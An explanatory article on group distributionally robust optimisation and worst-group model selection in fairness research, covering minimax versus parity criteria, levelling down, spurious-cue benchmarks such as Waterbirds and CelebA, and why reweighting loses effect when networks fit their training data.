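# Group distributionally robust optimisation, worst-group early stopping and hyperparameter search in fairness comparisons

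## What does it mean to judge a model by its worst-served group?

Machine-learning models learn from examples to predict things such as whether a chest X-ray shows disease, a borrower will repay or an online comment is abusive. Developers usually train and judge a model by its average performance over everyone in the data. This average can be high even when the model performs badly for a small group, so one response in algorithmic fairness research is to judge the model by the group it serves worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies this idea during training by minimising the largest of the groups' average losses. Worst-group early stopping and worst-group model selection keep the training objective unchanged and use performance on the worst-served group to choose which trained model to keep.

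### Training, tuning and scoring

A model's loss on an example is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the right answer. With the usual loss for classification, a model that gave the correct label a probability of 90% incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 10% incurs 2.30. Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples:

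$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $\ell$ the loss and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a handful of examples, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved along the way. Hyperparameters are settings that stay fixed during training, such as the learning rate (the size of each step), the batch size (the number of examples per step) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). A configuration is one choice of values for all the hyperparameters. A developer who tries twenty configurations and saves ten checkpoints from each has 200 candidate models and must pick one.

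Training data are a poor guide for choosing among models, because a large neural network can fit them almost perfectly. Developers therefore split their data into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing among them and a test set for the final score. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) set aside 16.7% of each of two X-ray collections for testing and split the rest into five parts. For every configuration, they trained five models, each on four of the parts, and used the remaining part to decide when to stop training and which configuration to keep.

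The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. Medical studies more often report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUC doesn't require a cut-off, so it is useful before anyone has decided how high a score should trigger treatment.

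### How a good average hides a bad group

Suppose a test set holds 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and a developer has three models to choose from.

| | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Accuracy, everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 35 points |
| Model 2 | 91% | 80% | 89.9% | 11 points |
| Model 3 | 78% | 78% | 78.0% | 0 points |

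Model 1 has the better average, though it is wrong about 40 of the 100 people in the smaller group. This is easy to miss because an average over everyone weights each group by its share of the data. Here, a one-point gain for the larger group raises the average nine times as much as a one-point gain for the smaller group.

Real gaps can be far wider. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) trained a neural network on clinical notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die. It was right for 89.5% of patients overall but only 19.0% in the worst of eight groups. The groups were defined by age, ethnicity and the outcome itself, so the low figure partly reflects poor accuracy on patients who died, regardless of their age or ethnicity. Sampling all eight groups equally during training raised worst-group accuracy to 66.8% but lowered average accuracy to 79.4%. The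 paper's own method raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% and lowered average accuracy to 76.2%. Whether such a large drop in average accuracy is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to miss a death than to raise a false alarm.

### Minimax fairness and parity

Minimax fairness is the view that the fairer of two models is the one whose worst-served group does better. In the notation of Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, lightly simplified, if $\epsilon_k(h)$ is the average error of model $h$ on group $k$, the minimax model is

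$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in H} \max_{1 \le k \le K} \epsilon_k(h)$$

where $H$ is the set of models under consideration. Nobody can usually tell whether a neural network has reached that optimum, so empirical studies use the definition as a ranking: Zhang and colleagues count one classifier as fairer than another if its largest group error is smaller. On accuracy or AUC, where high is good, the same rule prefers the model with the highest minimum. It selects Model 2 in the table.

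Parity, or group fairness, requires some score to be equal across groups. Demographic parity equalises the share of each group that receives a positive decision. Equal opportunity equalises the true positive rate (also called recall), which is the share of actual positives that the model identifies. Equalised odds also equalises the false positive rate. If the score is accuracy, Model 3 satisfies parity exactly but is worse than Model 2 for both groups.

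Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without benefiting anyone else. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recounts that philosophers including Derek Parfit had made it a standard objection to egalitarianism long before computer scientists encountered it. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) illustrate it with an imagined lung-cancer screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The operators first relabel some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. They stop when any more false alarms would be unacceptable, but a gap in recall remains. They can still close it by relabelling some white patients from high to low risk, which leaves more cancers among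 white patients undetected and helps no Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that ordinary parity methods do much the same thing, because these methods maximise accuracy subject to equality. Accuracy falls least when the predictions changed are those the model is least sure of, and both groups contain such cases. Moving the groups towards each other therefore loses less accuracy than raising one all the way to the other's level.

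An ideal minimax model offers some protection against levelling down, because no group has a higher error rate under it than under an equal-error model. If some model in $H$ has the same error rate $e$ in every group, its worst-group error is $e$. The minimax model has the lowest worst-group error available, so none of its groups has an error rate above $e$. However, several models can tie for that lowest worst-group error, and some of them may serve the other groups worse than they need to, so the minimax rule alone does not exclude levelling down. Diana and colleagues compared the two criteria on COMPAS, a set of 4,904 arrest records from Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Their minimax model had a worst-group error of about 0.325, with some groups as low as 0.295, while the equal-error model had an error of 0.38 to 0.39 for every group. These errors were measured on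 the training data, so they illustrate the theorem but are weaker evidence of how the models would perform on new people.

With large neural networks, parity methods can do something worse than levelling down. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained face classifiers with a penalty on the gap in true positive rates between men and women. As the gap shrank, accuracy fell for every group, including the worst. Their explanation is that such a network already fits its training data almost perfectly, so the groups are already near-equal there and the penalty has little error to redistribute. The gap that matters arises on new data, and injecting noise into training is one way to narrow it. They recommend reporting worst-group accuracy for this reason: a shrinking gap cannot then pass for an improvement. (Zhang and colleagues saw parity methods worsen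 every group on chest X-rays as well.)

### When each standard fits

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to choosing models by parity, but they still regard a gap between groups as a helpful warning that a system may be harming them differently. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, argue that parity suits the allocation of scarce resources such as intensive-care beds. A bed that goes to one patient is unavailable to another, so disparity between groups is itself the harm. A correct reading of one patient's scan takes nothing from the next patient, so for diagnosis they favour the minimax standard, which they consider closer to the medical duties to do good and avoid harm.

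The argument about scarce resources depends on the total being fixed. A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice required the company to bring the demographic mix of people who see a housing advertisement closer to the mix of those eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, showed that the terms let the platform comply by reducing access overall. They ran the same advertisements with and without Meta's correction and found that it narrowed the demographic mismatch but raised the cost per person reached, so a given budget reached fewer people. Parity is therefore a safer target when the total is fixed, as with a set number of beds, than when the system can reduce it.

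*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a medical use of the minimax standard. Its models minimise the highest rate of missed admissions in any patient subgroup, on the grounds that wrongly sending a patient home may do more harm than an unnecessary admission. They also maximise overall balanced accuracy, since needless admissions crowd the department and hurt everyone waiting. Without this second objective, a model that admitted everybody would be optimal, because it would miss no one in any group.

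The more serious difficulty with minimax fairness is that it compares raw losses between groups that may not be equally predictable. If one group's labels are so noisy that no model gets below 30% error, that group stays the worst whatever the developer does, and a model that lets every other group slide to 30% scores just as well. Martinez and colleagues remove this slack by considering only Pareto-efficient models, those in which no group can gain without another losing. Even then, a tiny gain for the noisy group can outweigh a large loss elsewhere. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose to measure instead how much of the possible improvement each group receives:

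$$\rho_g(f) = \frac{L_g^{\text{base}} - L_g(f)}{L_g^{\text{base}} - L_g^{\text{best}}}$$

where $L_g(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on group $g$, $L_g^{\text{base}}$ the loss of a simple baseline such as predicting the mean, and $L_g^{\text{best}}$ the loss of the best model for that group alone. They predicted the income of workers in North Dakota from age, a task with about ten times as much room for improvement among non-white workers as among white workers. Minimising the largest regret, meaning a group's distance from its own best model, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74%. Maximising the smaller value of $\rho_g$ gave both groups 57%. Group DRO minimises loss and not regret, so those figures are no measure of its performance, but it too treats a unit of loss as equally meaningful in every group.

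In practice the minimax and parity standards often agree. Martinez and colleagues show that with two groups, the Pareto-efficient model with the smallest gap between groups is also the one with the lowest worst-group loss. With three or more groups, these can be different models. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports experiments in which raising the worst group's performance sometimes improved parity measures and sometimes left them unchanged.

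### Where the idea came from

The philosophical source is John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that a just arrangement maximises the welfare of the worst-off group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) applied it to predictive accuracy in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They had in mind a feedback loop in which a speech recogniser makes more errors on a minority accent, some of those speakers stop using it, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the next model serves them even worse.

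Online services often do not know who belongs to which group, so the method of Hashimoto and colleagues works without group labels. It minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original. In effect, training ignores examples whose loss falls below a threshold and counts the rest by the square of the excess. The authors proved that this caps the loss of every group above a chosen minimum share of the population. They then tested it on a text autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard-American English, with ratings from paid online participants. Median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. (They simulated the longer-run changes in the user base from those answers.)

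The authors acknowledged that the high-loss examples the method finds need not match any group known to suffer discrimination, which they thought made it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions. They also noted that mislabelled outliers can look just like a minority, and accepted that the approach inherits the standard criticisms of Rawls, including extreme aversion to risk.

Later work used group labels again. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied group DRO to large neural networks. Martinez and colleagues also required Pareto efficiency and gave an algorithm that needs group labels only during training. Diana and colleagues cast the problem as a game. In each round, a regulator raises the weight of groups with high error, then a learner refits the model to the new weights. With $K$ groups, $\ln K / (2\epsilon^2)$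 rounds suffice to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, or about 280 rounds for four groups and a tolerance of 0.05. The guarantee assumes that the learner solves each reweighted problem exactly, which is realistic for linear regression but not for a neural network.

### Two kinds of group, and four data sets

"Group" has two meanings in this literature. In Zhang and colleagues' X-ray study, each demographic group consists of patients of one sex, one age band, or one race or ethnicity. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by combining the label with a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but not in some groups. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a model can score well by relying on the background, but it will then fail on waterbirds photographed on land.

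Groups defined by label and cue differ from demographic groups, and findings about one kind may not hold for the other. Where a cue misleads the model, a better solution exists, such as classifying the bird by its own appearance, and changing the training objective may push the model towards it. A gap between demographic groups can have other causes, such as noisier labels or harder cases, that reweighting cannot remove. The metrics differ too, because a group defined by label and cue contains only one label. AUC compares positives with negatives, so it is undefined within such a group, and studies report accuracy instead.

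Four data sets recur in work on spurious cues. Sagawa and colleagues obtained the accuracies below in 2019 with standard training, run until the models fitted their training data almost perfectly.

| Data set | Task | Cue | Training examples | Smallest training group | Test accuracy: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% / 60.0% |
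| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another | negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% / 65.7% |
| CivilComments | toxic or non-toxic online comment | mention of a demographic identity | varies by version | varies by grouping | not in the 2019 study |

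The smallest group makes up roughly 1% of the training data in each of the first three datasets. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of scenery. It is much smaller than the other datasets, and its training set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

Both meanings of "group" can apply to CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, because its cue is gender. Sagawa and colleagues divided it into four groups by hair colour and gender, while Zietlow and colleagues compared men with women. In CivilComments, the identities are those that a comment mentions, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, not necessarily those of its writer. One comment can mention several identities, so the groups may overlap, and studies differ in how finely they divide them.

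## How does group DRO train a model, and when does it fail?

Group DRO gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights throughout training so that the groups with the highest loss have the most influence on the next step. The reweighting can make little difference in a large network, which can reach near-zero training loss on every group at once. Sagawa and colleagues reported their largest gains when they combined the method with strong weight decay or very short training.

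### The objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of populations that the model might meet after training. It looks for the model with the lowest loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; L_Q(\theta)$$

Here $L_Q(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss on population $Q$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the worst case may be a population that nobody would ever encounter, and the model becomes needlessly cautious. Sagawa and colleagues use a narrower set. They divide the data into $m$ groups, write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$, and allow any mixture of the groups:

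$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

The possible values of $q$ form a shape called the probability simplex, which has one corner (or vertex) for each group. With two groups it is a line segment and with three a triangle. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss on group $g$, the loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, which is linear in $q$. It is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it reaches that value at the corner where the worst group has all the weight. The supremum over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to a maximum over $m$ groups:

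$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} L_Q(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose a model has losses of 0.2 and 1.0 on two groups. If the second group makes up a share $q$ of the population, the average loss is $0.2 + 0.8q$, which peaks at 1.0 when $q = 1$. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low average loss whatever the proportions of the groups, but its loss can still rise if the data within a group changes.

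Training uses the average loss over each group's training examples in place of $L_g$. Every training example needs a group label, but the trained model can make predictions without one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats the labels as a practical obstacle, because validation examples need them too and many data sets have none.

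### The training algorithm

The maximum over groups is awkward to minimise directly, since a small batch of examples gives only a noisy idea of which group is worst. Sagawa and colleagues go back to the version with weights, $\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, and update the model and the weights in alternation. It resembles the game between a regulator and a learner that Diana and colleagues described, except that the learner takes one small step per round and does not refit the whole model. Each round has four steps:

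1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q \, \ell(\theta; x, y))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

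With equal starting weights and a step size $\eta_q$ of 0, group DRO is balanced training, in which every group counts equally. The step size controls how far it moves away from balanced training.

For example, suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.0. The rule, as written in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022), updates both weights at once.

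| Step size $\eta_q$ | Group with loss 0.2, before dividing | Group with loss 1.0, before dividing | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.5\,e^{0.02} = 0.510$ | $0.5\,e^{0.1} = 0.553$ | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 1 | $0.5\,e^{0.2} = 0.611$ | $0.5\,e^{1} = 1.359$ | 0.31 and 0.69 |

The weight changes compound from one update to the next. If the losses stayed fixed, ten updates at a step size of 0.1 would have the same effect as one update at a step size of 1, and fifty would leave the second group with 98% of the weight. In real training, the extra weight should reduce the second group's loss. The weights stop changing only when all groups that still have weight have the same loss, and a group that is easy to fit can lose nearly all of its weight before that happens.

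An earlier group DRO algorithm simply picked the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual update also let them prove a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss after $T$ steps exceeds the lowest possible worst-group loss. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le \frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}} \, \sqrt{10\,(R^2 G^2 + B^2 \ln m)}$$

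where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps, and doubling the number of groups slightly more than doubles it. The proof requires a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys, and it applies to the average of the parameters over all steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and developers normally keep a single checkpoint, so for them the guarantee is only a reason to think the algorithm sensible. It costs little to run: an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes less than 5% longer or shorter than with standard training.

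### Could fixed weights do the same job?

If the loss is convex, a developer can skip group DRO's weight updates and train with its final group weights from the start. Sagawa and colleagues use standard duality theory to show that, in this case, the group DRO solution always minimises the average loss over some fixed mixture of the groups.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, extend part of this result to neural networks. They prove that at any local minimum of the worst-group loss, the loss on some fixed mixture of the groups has a gradient of zero. If no weighted average of the groups' gradients were zero, some direction would lower every group's loss. A small step in that direction would also lower the largest loss, so the starting point could not be a local minimum.

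A point with zero gradient can also be a local maximum. In a counterexample with one parameter and two data points, Sagawa and colleagues drew loss curves for which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while training with any fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou accept that such cases exist but doubt that they matter much in practice. The usual DRO algorithms take a descent step on a weighted loss at every iteration, so they would not settle at a local maximum of that loss either. Słowik and Bottou also call it a safe bet, without proving it, that very large networks have few strongly curved local maxima. They conclude that running such an algorithm is practically the same as training on a well-chosen mixture.

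On that view, group DRO finds the mixture. This is still useful, because the right weights depend on the solution and nobody knows them in advance. The common guess is balanced training, which weights each group by the inverse of its size, but this can be badly wrong for a small group that is easy to fit.

Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse. Any model that minimises the loss on a fixed mixture is a local minimum of a calibrated problem,

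$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \big( L_g(\theta) - r_g \big)$$

where each constant $r_g$ equals the model's own loss on group $g$. Choosing mixture weights therefore amounts to choosing how much loss is acceptable for each group. Plain group DRO makes the constants equal, which treats all groups as equally hard and so lets an unpredictable group, such as one photographed with bad cameras, dominate training. The authors suggest setting $r_g$ to the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach on group $g$ alone, which turns the objective into the largest regret.

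Group DRO therefore cannot bring any group's loss below that of the best possible model for that group. Słowik and Bottou recommend finding this lowest loss first and, if it is unacceptable, investigating the data or the model, since group DRO cannot help in that case. However, a model trained only on a small group's examples may have a much higher loss than the best possible model for that group, so for small groups they advise adding data from other groups and tuning its weight.

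### What happens when the model fits its training data

Group DRO, like standard training, minimises loss on the training examples. If a model has zero loss on every training example, its average loss and worst-group loss are both zero and cannot go lower. The model is then optimal for both methods, even if it fails on new examples from a small group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three of the data sets introduced earlier. For Waterbirds and CelebA they started from ResNet50, an image classifier, and for MultiNLI they started from BERT, a language model. Others had already trained both networks on large general data sets, and both are very small by 2026 standards. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard training before the slash and group DRO after it.

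| Setting | Data set | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 |
| Default | CelebA | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 94.8 / 94.7 |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.0 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
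| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

At default settings, both methods classified almost every training example correctly. Their worst-group test accuracy was the same on CelebA, at 41.1%, and differed by less than a point on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, group DRO was 16.9 points ahead, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as similar on all three data sets. This gap is consistent with the zero-loss argument. All models that fit the training data perfectly are equally good under both objectives, but there are many such models, and the two methods may arrive at different ones. The gap doesn't look like a fluke, because *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, He and colleagues,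 2026) reports very similar figures for group DRO with the same weak weight decay, 76.5% on Waterbirds and 42.0% on CelebA.

To test strong weight decay, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The models could then no longer fit every training example, so reducing errors in one group meant increasing them in another. Standard training sacrificed accuracy on the smallest groups, while group DRO kept their training accuracy above 93%. The stronger penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO kept most of its advantage on new images. On MultiNLI, they tried seven penalties between 0.01 and 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to the default or lower.

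Early stopping in these experiments means training for a small, fixed number of epochs, whereas worst-group early stopping monitors a validation score and stops when it is best. The image models trained for one epoch and BERT for three, regardless of the method. The default settings were 300 epochs for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 20 for MultiNLI. With 4,795 images and 128 images per step, one epoch on Waterbirds is only about 38 steps.

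Such a short run greatly reduces the accuracy of standard training on Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after one epoch and 60.0% after 300. Group DRO did better with the short run, reaching 86.0% after one epoch compared with 76.9% after 300. Most of the 79-point gap between the two methods after one epoch therefore comes from the baseline's drop in accuracy. CelebA is better evidence for group DRO, whose accuracy more than doubled with the short run, from 41.1% to 88.3%, while standard training fell from 41.1% to 25.0%. On MultiNLI, standard training barely changed and group DRO gained 11 points.

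The groups in these experiments matched the misleading cue exactly, but developers often can't define groups that precisely. Sagawa and colleagues tested less exact groups in CelebA by replacing gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and adding four irrelevant ones, including eyeglasses and smiling. Together with hair colour, these gave 64 groups. Group DRO with strong weight decay reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the exact groups and 37.8% for standard training.

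### The size adjustment

Even with strong weight decay, small groups lose more accuracy between training and test than large ones. In the Waterbirds model the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term to each group's training loss that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

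Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the average training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of training examples, and $C$ is a hyperparameter. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on overfitting, which typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

With $C = 2$, a group of 56 examples gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03. If the small group has a training loss of 0.10 and the large one 0.20, the adjusted values are 0.37 and 0.23. The small group still counts as the worst, so training keeps working on it until its loss is well below that of the large group. The same term would do nothing in standard training, because adding a constant to an average loss doesn't change which model minimises it. (In the calibrated problem of Słowik and Bottou, the adjustment is one particular choice of the constants.)

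On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the drop in accuracy from training to test varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. Worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds was highest at $C = 2$. At $C = 4$, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

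### How much tuning did the baseline get?

For the comparisons in the large table, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the learning rate for standard training and reused it for group DRO, which if anything favours standard training. But they did not choose the penalties or the number of epochs to suit standard training, and those choices matter more here.

In a separate benchmark from the same study, the researchers gave standard training its own hyperparameter search. For each method, they tried three strengths of weight decay on the image data sets, and for every model they kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. They also included balanced training, which samples every group with equal probability. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

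| | Standard training | Balanced training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

These are the fairest figures in the study, and they put group DRO ahead of standard training by 28, 41 and 11 points. On the two image data sets, however, balanced training achieves most of the same gain, with 24 of the 28 points on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. Group DRO leads balanced training by only 3.4 and 5.6 points, or about one and a half to two standard deviations. Those deviations reflect only the limited number of test examples, and including the variation between training runs would make the leads less certain still.

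Group DRO also had eight configurations to choose from on each image data set, compared with three for the other methods, because it could use any of six values of $C$ at one penalty strength. Sagawa and colleagues restricted the search over $C$ to one penalty to limit this advantage, but did not remove it. On Waterbirds, the size adjustment had added 5.9 points in the earlier comparison, more than group DRO's lead over balanced training, so the lead may come more from $C$ than from the changing weights. $C$ can't explain group DRO's result on MultiNLI, where they did not evaluate the adjustment. Balanced training overemphasised the rare group there and did worse than standard training, which is the best evidence in the study that adapting the weights helps in itself.

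Researchers still use the group DRO results that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, copied their figures for Waterbirds and CelebA instead of training group DRO again. Such a comparison is between a new method with its own tuning and a baseline whose hyperparameter search was designed by other researchers seven years earlier. Later studies obtained much stronger results from standard training on the same data.

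### Why weights stop mattering

The zero-loss argument shows that group DRO doesn't favour one model with zero loss over another. It doesn't explain why changing the weights so often leads to the same model. Byrd and Lipton investigated this with fixed weights in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), drawing on theory about linear classifiers.

A data set is separable if some classifier of the given type can get every training example right. Suppose a linear classifier has done so. Doubling all its parameters leaves the boundary between the classes where it was, but makes every prediction more confident and so lowers the loss. Training can therefore go on reducing the loss for ever by making the parameters larger. Let $s$ be their overall size and $d$ the distance of an example from the boundary. When $s$ is large, the loss on that example is roughly $e^{-sd}$.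 Giving the example a weight $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-sd} = e^{-s\,(d - \ln(w)/s)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln(w)/s$. For a weight of 256 the distance is 0.55 when $s$ is 10 and 0.0055 when $s$ is 1,000. As training continues the shift disappears, and the boundary settles in the position that keeps the nearest examples of both classes as far away as possible. This is the maximum-margin boundary, and it depends only on where the examples lie.

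Byrd and Lipton found much the same behaviour in neural networks, which are not linear. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs most of the ratios gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. When they took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, models with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The effect of the weights also faded when they trained BERT to recognise paraphrases.

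The weights keep their influence when the model cannot separate the data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) trained a linear model and a small neural network on interlocking crescents, which no straight line can separate. After 10,000 epochs, the linear model's boundary still depended on the weights because the model had to misclassify some points. The neural network could separate the crescents, and its boundary no longer depended on the weights.

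The weights in all these experiments stayed fixed during training, but group DRO changes its weights as it trains. Zhai and colleagues extended the theory to cover changing weights, and their proof is short for a linear model with squared-error loss. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters, so however the weights change, the parameters stay within the set of points that can be reached from the starting point by adding multiples of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in this set fits all the training data. Any weighting that reaches zero training error must end at that point, and so must standard training. In their test on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), standard training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved a similar result for very wide neural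 networks.

Weight decay changes the outcome because it stops the parameters from growing, so $\ln(w)/s$ no longer shrinks to zero. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it, and does not limit the size of the parameters. This fits the MultiNLI result at default settings, where BERT was trained with dropout and no weight decay, and group DRO made almost no difference. Zhai and colleagues add that mild weight decay is not enough, because a model that still fits its training data almost perfectly ends up close to the one that standard training would produce without any weight decay. Weight decay has to be strong enough to lower training accuracy noticeably, as it was in the runs of Sagawa and colleagues.

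Very short training works for a related reason, since it ends before the parameters have grown large. It also falls outside the theory of Zhai and colleagues, whose proofs assume linear or extremely wide models and unlimited training. A real network can depart from the theory even after 300 epochs, as the 17-point gap on Waterbirds at default settings shows. The theory is a good predictor of when group DRO is likely to make little difference, but it doesn't guarantee that outcome for real networks.

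Another remedy is to change the loss. Zhai and colleagues point to losses that fall as a power of the distance $d$ from the boundary, roughly $1/(sd)^{\alpha}$, rather than exponentially like the usual loss. Giving an example weight $w$ then has the same effect as dividing its distance by $w^{1/\alpha}$. This factor does not depend on $s$, so the weights still matter however long training lasts. The proof covers only linear classifiers.

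### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Some recent variants stop the weights from drifting too far from uniform. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that on small data sets with a large step size, the weights can collapse onto a single hard group. It adds a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights $q$ are from the uniform weights $u$. If the penalty has strength $\tau$, the best response of the weights has a closed form:

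$$\max_{q} \Big\{ \sum_g q_g L_g - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u) \Big\} = \tau \log \Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_g e^{L_g/\tau} \Big)$$

When $\tau$ is very large, this is the plain average of the group losses, as in balanced training, and when $\tau$ is close to zero, it is the worst-group loss. For the losses of 0.2 and 1.0 used earlier, $\tau = 1$ gives a value of 0.68 and weights of 0.31 and 0.69.

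Shen and colleagues use a squared penalty for the same purpose and set its strength using the validation data. Compared with group DRO under strong weight decay, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 85.4% to 87.5% on CelebA and from 84.2% to 87.1% on Waterbirds, but lowered average accuracy by 3.4 and 5.3 points respectively. The comparison is not quite even, because their method also fits most of the network to the validation data, which group DRO normally uses only to choose between models. This helps considerably on Waterbirds, because half of the waterbirds in the validation set appear on land, compared with 5% in the training set.

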